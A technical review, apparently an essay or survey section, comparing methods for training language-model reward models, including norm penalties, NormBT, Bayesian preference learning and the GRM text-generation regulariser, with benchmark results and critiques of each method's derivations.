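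The penalty improved accuracy on all the out-of-domain sets, by at most 1.2 points. It is unclear why it helped, because the published formula doesn't match the explanation. The formula squares the batch's average score, which gives every answer in the batch the same gradient. Hong and colleagues say that the penalty pulls back outliers, and they give a gradient proportional to each answer's own score, which belongs to a different penalty, the average of the squared scores. Under the published formula, a batch with one score of 100, one of −100 and otherwise only zeros would have a penalty of zero. If they trained with that formula, the penalty kept scores centred on zero without restraining outliers on opposite sides of zero.

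Three other losses give a mixed picture of the hypothesis:

- Adding terms that push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down made results worse on every test set and backbone. Hong and colleagues had predicted this, because the extra terms should spread the hidden states even further.
- A hinge loss, which stops rewarding a pair once its gap reaches a fixed size, helped the Llama models slightly on some test sets but did worse than the ordinary loss with both Qwen models. A limit on the gap was therefore not enough to improve generalisation reliably.
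- Dividing the gap by the combined size of the two scores gave the worst results everywhere. Hong and colleagues conclude that the norms carry some useful information. But this loss also caps the normalised gap at about 1.4, so even a perfectly ordered pair never reaches a probability above 0.80.

Hong and colleagues also trained reward models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers. The good answer has a plainer style than the bad one in hard pairs and a more elaborate style in easy pairs. As λ rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, accuracy on hard pairs increased from 47.9% to 55.7%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.4% to 81.9%. The larger penalty seems to have made the models rely less on style, but overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

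One of their measurements is closer to the idea of feature distortion. The effective rank of a set of hidden states is roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially. If they varied equally in 30 directions and not at all in the others, it would be 30. For an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the effective rank was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench. For the model trained with the penalty, it was 33.5 and 33.6. Hong and colleagues take the difference between the ordinary model's two values as a sign of overfitting. But the two models had almost the same effective rank on RM-Bench, whose text was unfamiliar to them, so there is no sign that the ordinary model's hidden states for new text had become poorer. The paper doesn't report the effective rank before preference training, so it is also unclear which model changed more.

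An independent test casts further doubt on the norm hypothesis. Xie and colleagues trained reward models on the Gemma-2B backbone and scored them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Models trained with the ordinary loss averaged 72.25%, and adding Hong and colleagues' penalty gave 72.23%. Xie and colleagues also tried layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state before it reaches the reward head and so should remove most of the variation in norm, but the average was again 72.25%. The test covered only one small backbone and one dataset, but if widely spread norms were the main cause of poor generalisation, at least one of these changes should have helped.

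### The distance between the two answers

Xie and colleagues instead blame the Bradley-Terry loss for producing only small updates on pairs with similar hidden states, where the model most needs to learn fine distinctions. They grouped pairs with nearly the same reward gap and found that, within each group, the gradient grew steadily with the distance between the two hidden states. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had both the shortest distances and the smallest gradients.

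Their fix, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight:

weight = average distance / distance for this pair

The running average gives 90% of its weight to its previous value and 10% to the current batch. If the average distance is 20, a pair 5 units apart gets a weight of 4 and a pair 40 units apart gets 0.5. Training treats these weights as constants, so the model can't lower its loss just by changing the distances that set them.

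The average RewardBench score rose in all four combinations of backbone and dataset:

| Backbone and training data | Average, ordinary loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
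| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

Most of the gain came from reasoning, and scores in other categories sometimes fell slightly. Xie and colleagues found that the pairs only NormBT got right were concentrated among those whose two responses had similar hidden states, as their explanation predicts. Without the running average, the Gemma-2B score dropped to 67.8%, well below the score with the ordinary loss.

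These results suggest another reason why reward models miss subtle errors. The backbone may still be able to detect them, but the ordinary loss may have given the model too little training on the pairs where detecting them matters.

### Keeping preference probabilities below 1

Jiwoo Hong, who led the work on hidden-state norms, later addressed confidence directly with Shao Tang and Zhipeng Wang in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. Their reward model first reads some example preferences and then gives each answer two numbers, a utility u and a confidence s. The difference between the two utilities gives a preference probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model:

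μ = σ(u_p − u_r)

The confidence numbers determine how certain the model is about that probability. Together, the outputs define a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with mean μ and a concentration τ that is larger when the model is more certain.

The loss has two parts. The first falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the observed preference. The second is λ times the KL divergence between the model's Beta distribution and a uniform distribution, under which every preference probability is equally likely. This term constrains the Beta distribution for a pair of answers, unlike the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which constrains the policy.

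If the model could set its outputs freely for every pair, the loss would be lowest at

μ\* = (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ)

which is always below 1. How far below depends heavily on λ.

| KL weight λ | Best probability μ\* | Corresponding utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 2.40 |
| 0.00625 | 0.994 | 5.08 |

The last row is a realistic case. The main version of the method divides the KL weight by the number of examples, so a starting weight of 0.1 with 16 examples gives 0.00625. The optimal gap is still finite, but fairly large.

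The KL term helped the model follow its examples in the right proportion. The researchers reversed some of the example preferences and checked how often the model reversed its judgements to match. With 32 examples, the average mismatch was 0.25 without the KL term and 0.10 with it. On ordinary ranking, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, only 0.6 points above a standard Bradley-Terry model, which scored 70.2% without examples.

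A finite optimum does not guarantee better ranking, either. Label smoothing, an older technique, creates one by replacing each label of 1 with a slightly lower value. With a label of 0.9, the best reward gap is about 2.2. In Xie and colleagues' comparison on Gemma-2B, label smoothing lowered the average RewardBench score from 72.3% to 70.0%.

Iterative data smoothing, the sum-to-zero penalty, NormBT and the Beta prior all leave next-token prediction out of the loss, so any improvement they bring is a baseline for judging how much a text-generation loss helps.

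### Testing language ability itself

The most direct test would be to reattach the original LM head and compare the average next-token loss on held-out text before and after preference-only training. Researchers often express this loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. If the loss rose from 2.0 to 2.3, perplexity would rise from 7.4 to 10.0, roughly as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens instead of seven.

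A rise in perplexity would support the claim that reward training erodes a model's language ability, but not yet the claim that this loss makes the model worse at judging unfamiliar pairs. To test the second claim, researchers would have to repeat the measurement throughout training and check whether accuracy on unfamiliar pairs falls as perplexity rises. They would also need a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, because any training on a narrow set of texts can make a language model worse at predicting other texts.

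Proponents offer less direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues say their text-generation training will "safeguard the foundational linguistic proficiency" of the small reward model. They evaluate the method on reward-model benchmarks and in reinforcement learning, but neither measures how well the backbone predicts text.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) states a closely related finding in its title. A language world model is a language model that predicts what will happen next in some environment, for example after an agent takes an action. Distorted outcome probabilities would be a loss of predictive ability, but a narrow one, because a model could misjudge how likely a plan is to succeed and still predict ordinary prose well.

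DPO offers another indirect comparison, since it trains a language model on preference pairs while keeping the LM head. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Noam Razin and co-authors described how DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer and shift it to unintended answers, an effect they call likelihood displacement. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

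So a preference loss can badly distort what a language model is likely to write. But DPO acts directly on token probabilities, whereas the loss for a reward head never uses the LM head, so the effect may differ in size in reward models. Also, a model that answers "Yes" when it should answer "No" hasn't lost its language ability.

Embedding models are closer to reward models in that their training also uses hidden states for something other than predicting text. An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text, which a search engine can use to find similar documents, for example. In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model called GritLM on both embedding and text generation. It matched models trained for only one of the two tasks, which shows that one backbone can do both with no obvious loss in performance.

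This result is mixed evidence for the argument about reward models. It supports the idea that a text-generation loss can preserve a backbone's ability to generate text. But the embedding-only model produced embeddings of about the same quality without that loss, so keeping that ability brought no clear benefit on the embedding task. Embedding training also differs from preference training because it pulls related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart, which uses many directions of the hidden state instead of a single reward vector.

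Generative reward models, which are trained with a text loss, can also end up with narrow abilities. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that most judges fine-tuned to write verdicts comparing two answers had overfitted to that format. When asked to score one answer or choose among several, they largely failed to reply in the required form. If the same thing happens in a discriminative reward model, a text-generation loss on a narrow set of answers might preserve little more than the ability to produce similar answers.

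There is also evidence that useful abilities survive preference-only training. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same combined data, using different backbones. The one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, from a model family that is strong at mathematics, scored 71.6% on maths questions, while the one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is ten times as large, scored 69.9%. Earlier training also made a difference. Averaged over all subjects, a reward model built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 64.9%, while one built on the version trained to follow instructions scored 72.8%.

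Malik and colleagues also gave their reward models answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each reward model tended to rank the answers of its own base model, or of a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models did. This may be because the hidden states still encode which text was likely under the base model. These comparisons show that preference-only training left enough of the base model's earlier strengths intact to affect how the reward model ranks answers, but they can't show how much ability was lost during training, because all the scores come from finished reward models.

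## Controlled experiments: adding a text-generation loss on the preference data

Changing the training tests the argument more directly. If preference training damages the backbone in a way that hurts ranking, a loss that protects the backbone should produce a reward model that ranks unfamiliar answers better. Yang and colleagues tried this in 2024 with GRM, the "generalizable reward model", the origin of the current method. The GSM8K verifiers were trained jointly before GRM, but Yang and colleagues added a rationale based on feature distortion and a comparison with several other ways of training on the same preference pairs.

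### Two heads on one backbone

GRM keeps the original LM head and puts a reward head next to it. Both heads take the same hidden states as input, and training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = (1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text-generation loss

The weight α is 0.01 by default. The Bradley-Terry loss still acts through the reward head at the last token, while the text-generation loss acts through the LM head at every token of the answer. An update that separates two answers slightly better but makes good answers much harder to predict can now raise the total loss. The method needs no extra data because the text comes from the preference pairs. The finished model can score answers without its LM head.

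The default GRM reward head is larger than the usual single linear layer, with a layer of 1,024 units, a ReLU that sets negative values to zero, and a linear output. Yang and colleagues also trained a variant with a linear head, for which a smaller α of 0.001 worked better. Their baseline reward models have linear heads, so the default GRM differs from the baselines in both the extra loss and the shape of the head.

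### The argument from an adversarial policy

Feature distortion is one motive for the extra loss. The other is a derivation in which the reward model plays against a policy that tries to exploit it. The reward model minimises

Bradley-Terry loss + γ × (the highest J that any policy can reach)

where

J = average reward of the policy's answers − β × KL divergence from the reference model

and γ and β are positive weights. A reward model that gives very high scores to strange answers offers the policy an easy target, which makes J large and adds to the loss. Two other papers from 2024 had used objectives of this kind to improve DPO: Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, and Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*.

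For a given reward r, the policy with the highest J has a known form:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log π\*(y|x) − β log π_ref(y|x) + β log Z(x)

Averaging this reward over the answers of π\* and subtracting the KL penalty leaves only β log Z(x), so the highest possible J is the average of β log Z(x) over the prompts.

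Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. However, the formula for r holds for any answer, so one can average it over answers from a more convenient source. Cen and colleagues choose a fixed "calibration policy" and admit only reward functions under which its answers have an average reward of zero. Such a restriction is needed because the Bradley-Terry loss ignores a constant added to all the scores for a prompt, while J does not. With the average reward at zero, the formula becomes

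highest J = −β × average of [log π\*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

with the average taken over the calibration policy's answers. The reference model never changes, so only log π\* affects training. If the calibration answers are the preferred answers in the dataset, what remains is an SFT loss on π\*.

To derive the DPO version, Yang and colleagues split off a share α of the Bradley-Terry loss, the other half of the objective, and replace r in that share with the formula above. Z(x) cancels in the reward gap, which leaves the DPO loss for π\*. They then give the two extra losses independent weights, but in practice use one at a time.

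### Where GRM departs from the derivation

The first step that lacks rigour is the use of preferred answers for calibration. Nothing in GRM's training gives those answers an average reward of zero, and we should expect them to score higher than the rejected answers whatever the average is. This is easy to fix by explicitly subtracting the average reward of a baseline policy from J, as Liu and colleagues do. Adding a constant to the scores then has no effect, and they reach the same SFT loss without requiring any average to be zero. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise defines a calibrated value that does not change when a constant is added to the scores. The baseline still has to resemble answers that the dataset covers, which is why Liu and colleagues also choose the preferred answers.

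The second step, in which GRM replaces π\* with the LM head, matters more. In the derivation, π\* is the policy implied by the reward, so changing π\* also changes the scores. The LM head has its own weights and can change while the scores stay the same.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, three possible answers, a, b and c, have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 under the reference model. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the judge preferred a to b. If a reward model scores a at 2, b at 0 and the unseen answer c at 5, then with β = 1 the implied policy π\* picks a only 18% of the time, and the SFT loss on a is 1.72. If the score of c falls to 0, π\* picks a 86% of the time, and the SFT loss drops to 0.15. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.127 in both cases, so only the SFT loss penalises the inflated score.

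In GRM, the LM head could assign a probability of 86% to a while the reward head still scored c at 5. The SFT loss would then be low and would not penalise the inflated score. Training the LM head can affect the score of c only indirectly, by changing hidden states that the reward head also uses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they "relax the relationship" between the reward and the policy. They point out that an exact version would need Z(x), and that the shared hidden states still link the two heads to some extent.

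This also means that Liu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to GRM. Their theorem concerns the policy that does best against the most pessimistic reward still compatible with the data. It bounds how far that policy can fall short of any other policy that the data cover well, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N preference pairs. To extend the result to the SFT loss, they have to swap the order of the maximum over policies and the minimum over rewards. The swap is valid under conditions that hold for linear reward functions, among others, but nobody has shown that a transformer's reward functions meet them. Even if they did, the theorem would apply to π\* and not to a separate LM head.

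The adversarial argument therefore gives a good reason to add an SFT loss to DPO, where the language model is both the policy and the implicit reward model. For GRM, the argument is closer to an inspiration than a justification, because any improvement in ranking from the extra loss must come through the hidden states, and the derivation does not show how.

### Three text-generation losses

Yang and colleagues tested three losses on the LM head. In the formulas below, π is the LM head's distribution, y_p is the preferred answer and y_r is the rejected one.

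| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β log [π(y_p)/π_ref(y_p)] − β log [π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)]) |
| Reference-free DPO | −log σ(β log [π(y_p)/π(y_r)]) |
| SFT | −log σ(β log π(y_p)) |

Only the DPO version with a reference model needs to keep a copy of the original model in memory, to supply π_ref. Only the SFT version directly trains the model to predict text well. Both DPO versions depend on how the probabilities of the two answers compare, so their losses can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The same weakness leads to likelihood displacement in ordinary DPO. The reference-free version also doesn't compare the LM head with the original language model.

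The SFT term is small at first. For a preferred answer of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 per token, the log-likelihood is −100. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(−10), or almost exactly 10, and multiplying by α = 0.01 reduces it to 0.1. The Bradley-Terry loss starts at 0.69, about seven times as much.

As training goes on, the SFT regulariser's influence relative to the reward loss can grow many times over on pairs that the model has learned. The update factor of the Bradley-Terry loss, 1 − σ(Δ), shrinks towards zero as the reward gap Δ widens. The corresponding factor for the SFT loss stays close to 1, because even a well-trained language model gives a long answer a log-likelihood far below zero.

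Because that factor hardly changes, the sigmoid makes little difference except on very short answers. Each unit of log-likelihood changes the total loss by about α × β, or 0.001, so an ordinary SFT loss, −log π(y_p), would have the same effect with a weight of 0.001. Yang and colleagues also tried this ordinary loss, and 0.001 was the better of the two weights they report. With that weight and 40,000 training pairs, the reward model scored 80.7% on the HHH-Alignment test described below, against 72.4% with a weight of 0.005.

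The plain form with a weight of 0.001 and the default GRM use nearly the same training procedure, so the differences between their results also give a rough idea of the noise. With 40,000 pairs, they differ by 0.7 points on the in-distribution test and by 2.0 and 1.0 points on two out-of-distribution tests. Smaller differences between methods probably mean little, especially as the published accuracy tables give a single figure for each setting, without error bars.

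### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

The main experiments used Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs from several sources. Yang and colleagues trained on subsets of 400,000 and 40,000 pairs and held back 8,000 others as the in-distribution test. For out-of-distribution tests, they used HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness; MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of chatbot answers; and RewardBench, which has sections on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

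They trained for two epochs because the validation loss levelled off during the second and did not improve in the third. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA limits how much the backbone can change, so these experiments may understate the damage that unrestricted training would do.

The baselines were:

- a frozen backbone, on which only a nonlinear reward head was trainable;
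- the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss;
- a margin loss, −log σ(Δ − m), which demands a larger reward gap where the dataset's own scores for the two answers differ more;
- label smoothing;
- an ensemble that averages the scores of three reward models trained from different random seeds.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. The first figure in each cell is for 400,000 training pairs and the second for 40,000.

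| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 63.8 / 63.9 | 66.4 / 68.6 | 69.5 / 68.2 | – |
| Ordinary loss | 72.1 / 68.8 | 73.4 / 70.3 | 71.2 / 69.1 | 68.2 / 64.5 |
| Margin | 72.0 / 69.6 | 75.0 / 69.8 | 72.6 / 71.0 | 70.2 / 66.1 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 / 68.5 | 72.1 / 68.8 | 71.2 / 71.9 | 70.6 / 61.1 |
| Ensemble | 72.8 / 69.9 | 76.8 / 72.2 | 73.7 / 71.1 | 71.0 / 65.2 |
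| GRM, DPO | 73.8 / 70.2 | 79.2 / 71.6 | 73.4 / 71.3 | – |
| GRM, reference-free DPO | 73.9 / 71.4 | 79.7 / 76.6 | 73.0 / 72.1 | 70.2 / 66.6 |
| GRM, SFT | 73.2 / 71.5 | 79.8 / 78.7 | 73.4 / 73.0 | 70.8 / 66.8 |

GRM with the SFT loss beat the reward model trained with the ordinary loss on every test, with both amounts of data. The largest gain was on HHH-Alignment, where accuracy rose by 6.4 points with 400,000 training pairs and by 8.4 with 40,000. But HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so a score around 75% has a standard error of about three points.

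GRM's lead was smaller or absent in other comparisons. With 400,000 pairs, the ensemble scored slightly higher than GRM with the SFT loss on MT-Bench (73.7% to 73.4%) and RewardBench (71.0% to 70.8%), though it requires training three models. The linear-head variant of GRM scored 71.5% on RewardBench, half a point above the ensemble. With 40,000 pairs, the default GRM was only 0.7 points ahead of the margin loss on RewardBench, and the linear variant with reference-free DPO scored 61.7%, below the ordinary loss.

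The strength of the baseline also matters. Xie and colleagues' ordinary Gemma-2B model, also trained on Unified-Feedback, averaged 72.3% on RewardBench, higher than any of these GRM models. The training settings may have differed, but the four-point difference between the two ordinary baselines is larger than GRM's gain with the default head at either amount of data.

The three text-generation losses performed about equally well on 400,000 pairs. This counts somewhat against the idea that GRM works by preserving text prediction, because the two DPO versions preserve it poorly. On 40,000 pairs, the SFT loss was clearly ahead on HHH-Alignment, which fits the idea better. But reference-free DPO also beat DPO with a reference model by five points there, which fits it less well, because only the version with a reference model ties the LM head to the original language model. The comparison was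 also not quite even. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes up the probability of the preferred answer half as strongly as the SFT loss does with the same α.

### Larger backbones

The gains were larger for Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, when training data were scarce. The table gives its results on RewardBench.

| Method | Average, 400K pairs | Average, 40K pairs | Reasoning, 40K pairs |
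|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 76.3 | 68.2 | 57.9 |
| Margin | 74.5 | 62.8 | 43.6 |
| Label smoothing | 76.3 | 72.1 | 79.7 |
| Ensemble | 76.6 | 69.3 | 59.0 |
| GRM, SFT | 77.6 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| GRM, SFT, linear head | 79.5 | 78.3 | 82.5 |

When trained on a tenth of the data, the ordinary reward model lost eight points and the linear GRM lost only about one. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that GRM is much less sensitive to dataset size. On 40,000 pairs, GRM scored ten points higher than the ordinary reward model.

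About 60% of that ten-point lead comes from the reasoning section, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Label smoothing raised it almost as far, to 79.7%, without any text-generation loss. Both terms in the printed formula for label smoothing contain the same reward gap, which is probably a misprint. As printed, the formula equals 0.8 times the ordinary loss, and the AdamW optimiser would largely cancel out that change of scale. If the formula was used as printed, the 22-point gain from label smoothing is mostly random variation between training runs. Either way, a gain of that size on reasoning did not require protecting the backbone's language ability.

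GRM's advantage on difficult chat and safety is harder to dismiss. Trained on 40,000 pairs, the default version scored 54.2% on difficult chat and 83.6% on safety, compared with 50.7% and 74.7% for the ordinary loss and 47.1% and 67.5% for label smoothing.

The largest model was Llama 3 8B Instruct. Yang and colleagues trained all of its parameters, without LoRA, for one epoch on a public dataset of about 700,000 pairs. It averaged 87.0% on RewardBench, against 84.7% for FsfairX, an existing reward model trained from the same starting model on the same data. Reasoning again accounted for most of the difference, rising from 86.4% to 92.3%, while ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 98.6%. This is the best evidence that the method works beyond small models and LoRA. But the two models came from separate training efforts, so differences in batch size, learning rate or other settings could account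 for some of the 2.3-point gap.

### Sensitivity to the weight, and later tests

The weight α affected GRM's results more than any other setting Yang and colleagues examined. On HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, intermediate values did better than 0 or 0.1. The poor result at 0 suggests that the larger reward head is not what makes GRM work. Adding a second hidden layer to the head slightly improved results on MT-Bench and RewardBench but worsened them on HHH-Alignment.

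Other researchers had less success. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained GRM on 40,000 pairs with text-generation loss weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Its RewardBench average swung between about 45% and 65% and stayed below that of their ordinary reward model throughout. They argue that predicting text and ranking answers are conflicting goals, so combining them makes training unstable.

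The larger weights are not a fair test of the method. In the original formula, a weight of 1 removes the reward loss, and a weight of 10 would reverse its sign. Even if Zhang and colleagues added the weighted text loss to an intact reward loss, an SFT loss of 10 would dwarf a reward loss of 0.69 at a weight of 1. They also tried no weight below 0.01, although the linear version of GRM works best at 0.001. The result at 0.01 is more troubling for GRM, since that is the recommended weight for the default head. Zhang and colleagues used half the original learning rate and were promoting a rival method, but a robust advantage should have persisted at the lower learning rate.

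Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tested GRM on Gemma-2 2B, the successor to Gemma 2B. With 40,000 pairs, the SFT version improved on the ordinary loss on all four tests:

| Test | Gemma 2B, ordinary → GRM | Gemma-2 2B, ordinary → GRM |
|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | 68.8 → 71.5 | 74.5 → 75.8 |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3 → 78.7 | 84.2 → 85.5 |
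| MT-Bench | 69.1 → 73.0 | 73.3 → 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 64.5 → 66.8 | 75.7 → 77.3 |

The gains were all smaller than with the older backbone, and on HHH-Alignment the improvement shrank from 8.4 points to 1.3. This may count against the explanation that GRM helps mainly by protecting good pretrained features, since a better backbone has better features to lose and might be expected to benefit more. In Kumar and colleagues' image experiments, it was the better pretrained model that fine-tuning harmed on unfamiliar data. But there is less room for improvement above 84%, so the smaller gain does not rule the explanation out.

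GRM brought no improvement on RM-Bench. On Gemma 2B, Duan and colleagues found an overall accuracy of 57.1% for the SFT version and 57.3% for the ordinary loss. On the hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, accuracy was 32.0% with GRM and 33.6% without it. Both scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models evidently preferred elaborate formatting to correct content. The publicly released 8B GRM model with the SFT loss does better on the hard pairs, at 48.6% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but that is still no better than guessing. The SFT loss gives the model no obvious reason to ignore style. If the preferred answers in the training data tend to be long and elaborately formatted, the loss trains the LM head to produce similar answers.

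### Tuned and frozen backbones on little data

The feature-distortion theory predicts that a reward model with a tuned backbone can do worse on unfamiliar data than one with a frozen backbone. In the main table, the tuned model does better, and its lead grows with more data. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only 8,000 training pairs.

| Method, 8,000 pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
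|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| Tuned backbone, ordinary loss | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

As predicted, tuning the backbone raised in-distribution accuracy by 3.9 points and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy on HHH-Alignment by 3.7. On MT-Bench, the tuned and frozen backbones were equally accurate. Yang and colleagues describe the tuned model's out-of-distribution results as worse and treat them as a demonstration of feature distortion, but only HHH-Alignment supports this, and the difference there is about eight comparisons.

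They accept that the harm disappears when the dataset is large enough. On HHH-Alignment, the tuned backbone scored 1.7 points higher than the frozen one with 40,000 pairs and seven points higher with 400,000. Yet GRM improved on the ordinary loss by 6.4 points with 400,000 pairs. Tuning may still do some damage at that size that its benefits outweigh, but comparing it with a frozen backbone can't show this.

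GRM also raised accuracy on the familiar test by 2.9 points with 8,000 pairs, more than the 2.1 points it gained on MT-Bench. Protecting features that matter only outside the training data would not produce this. The larger gain on familiar data looks more like the effect of a general regulariser or an additional source of information about good answers, both of which can help on familiar data when there is little of it.

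The baselines don't include head-first training, the remedy suggested by the feature-distortion theory, which would address the problem of the random head without a text-generation loss. GRM also starts with a random reward head, and its LM head only opposes some of the resulting changes to the hidden states. If head-first training produced the same gains as GRM, feature distortion would be a convincing explanation. If it produced none while GRM still helped, the benefit would have to come from some other effect of the text-generation loss.

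### Preferred answers compared with ordinary text

The preferred answers in the SFT loss are both samples of fluent language and examples of what judges like. To test whether other text would work as well, Yang and colleagues replaced them with an equal number of samples from RedPajama, an open dataset of web pages, scientific papers and books for pretraining language models.

| Text-generation loss | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
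|---|---|---|---|
| None, 40K pairs | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Pretraining text, 40K pairs | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 |
| Preferred answers, 40K pairs | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| None, 400K pairs | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Pretraining text, 400K pairs | 73.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |
| Preferred answers, 400K pairs | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Of the GRM results, this one most strongly supports the language-ability argument. The pretraining text contains no information about which chatbot answers people prefer, but using it still improved every score. With 400,000 pairs it did about as well as using the preferred answers, and with 40,000 it produced nearly the whole gain on MT-Bench. Whatever the mechanism is, much of the improvement doesn't depend on examples of good answers.

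On HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs, though, the pretraining text produced only half the gain that the preferred answers did, 4.2 points compared with 8.4. If the loss only preserved general language ability, a broad sample of text should work at least as well as a narrow set of chatbot answers. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning what good answers look like. This would also explain why the preferred answers lose their advantage with 400,000 pairs, when the reward loss alone supplies far more information about good answers.

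Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the preferred answers work better because they are closer to the prompts and answers that the reward model scores. On this view, the loss still preserves language ability, but mainly the part that helps with conversations. The pretraining samples may also have differed in length from the preferred answers. Since the loss sums log-probabilities over tokens, the same α would then have given the two kinds of text different amounts of influence on the backbone.

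Yang and colleagues also tested a regulariser that uses the preferred answers without a text-generation loss. They started from the exact adversarial objective, written entirely in terms of the reward. One term raises the scores of preferred answers, and another, containing Z(x), holds down the scores of all the answers a policy might give. They dropped the second term because it took too much computation and replaced the first with −log σ(r(x, y_p)), which is more stable. With 40,000 pairs, this "positive regularisation" left the HHH-Alignment score at 70.0% and lowered the RewardBench score from 64.5% to 63.2%. With 400,000 pairs, it raised HHH-Alignment from 73.4% to 75.0% and RewardBench from 68.2% to 69.8%, but GRM raised both scores more.

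They conclude that GRM is more effective than another method with a similar derivation. But the missing term is the one that would have lowered the inflated score of answer c in the three-answer example, so the experiment does not test the adversarial argument. It does show that pushing up the scores of preferred answers is not enough to reproduce GRM's gains, and that the loss has to act on the hidden states in some other way.

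Training the LM head on the rejected answers would be a sharper test. The rejected answers are mostly fluent and similar to the preferred ones in topic, format and length, so training on them should preserve conversational language about equally well. If it improved the ranking as much as training on the preferred answers does, learning from good examples could not be the reason for the improvement. If it helped much less, much of the SFT loss's benefit would come from the quality of the answers, and the name "text-generation regulariser" would be misleading.

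## Controlled experiments: other auxiliary losses

GRM's results leave open whether predicting text improves the ranking or whether almost any informative second task would work as well. Other researchers have trained classifiers and reward models with auxiliary losses, which are added for their effect on the main task. Only some of these losses involve language modelling, so comparing them gives an indirect answer.

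### Precedents in classification and verification

The idea is older than reward models for chatbots. In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, introduced the model that researchers now call GPT-1. They pretrained a 12-layer transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books, added a linear output layer, and fine-tuned the network on labelled tasks such as sentiment classification. During fine-tuning they maximised

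log-probability of the correct label + λ × log-probability of the input text

with λ = 0.5. They reported that the second term improved generalisation and made training converge faster.

Radford and colleagues repeated the training without the auxiliary loss, and the results were less favourable to it. The loss helped on tasks about whether one sentence follows from another and on spotting duplicate questions from the website Quora, but the model's average score over eight tasks was 74.7 with it and 75.0 without it. They concluded that larger datasets benefit from the loss and smaller ones do not, whereas GRM's advantage tended to be larger with less data. The comparison is useful because the input text does not reveal the correct label, so the loss could not teach the classifier its task in the way that preferred answers might teach a reward model.

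The GSM8K verifiers resemble GRM more closely. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) trains a scoring head to predict, at every token, whether a solution will turn out to be correct, using sampled solutions labelled correct or incorrect. It adds the verifier loss to the language-modelling loss without weights and draws equal amounts of data for each. Because there are 100 sampled solutions for every original one, each original solution comes up about 100 times in a single pass over the samples.

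In their ablation, the joint objective worked better than the verifier loss alone. The researchers reasoned that a verifier should judge a generator's solutions better if it can model the kind of text the generator produces. Starting the verifier from the generator instead of the original pretrained model also worked slightly better, which fits this explanation. But the language-modelling data were worked solutions to the same maths problems, so the joint objective also gave the verifier much more training in mathematics.

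### HAF-RM: a second preference loss

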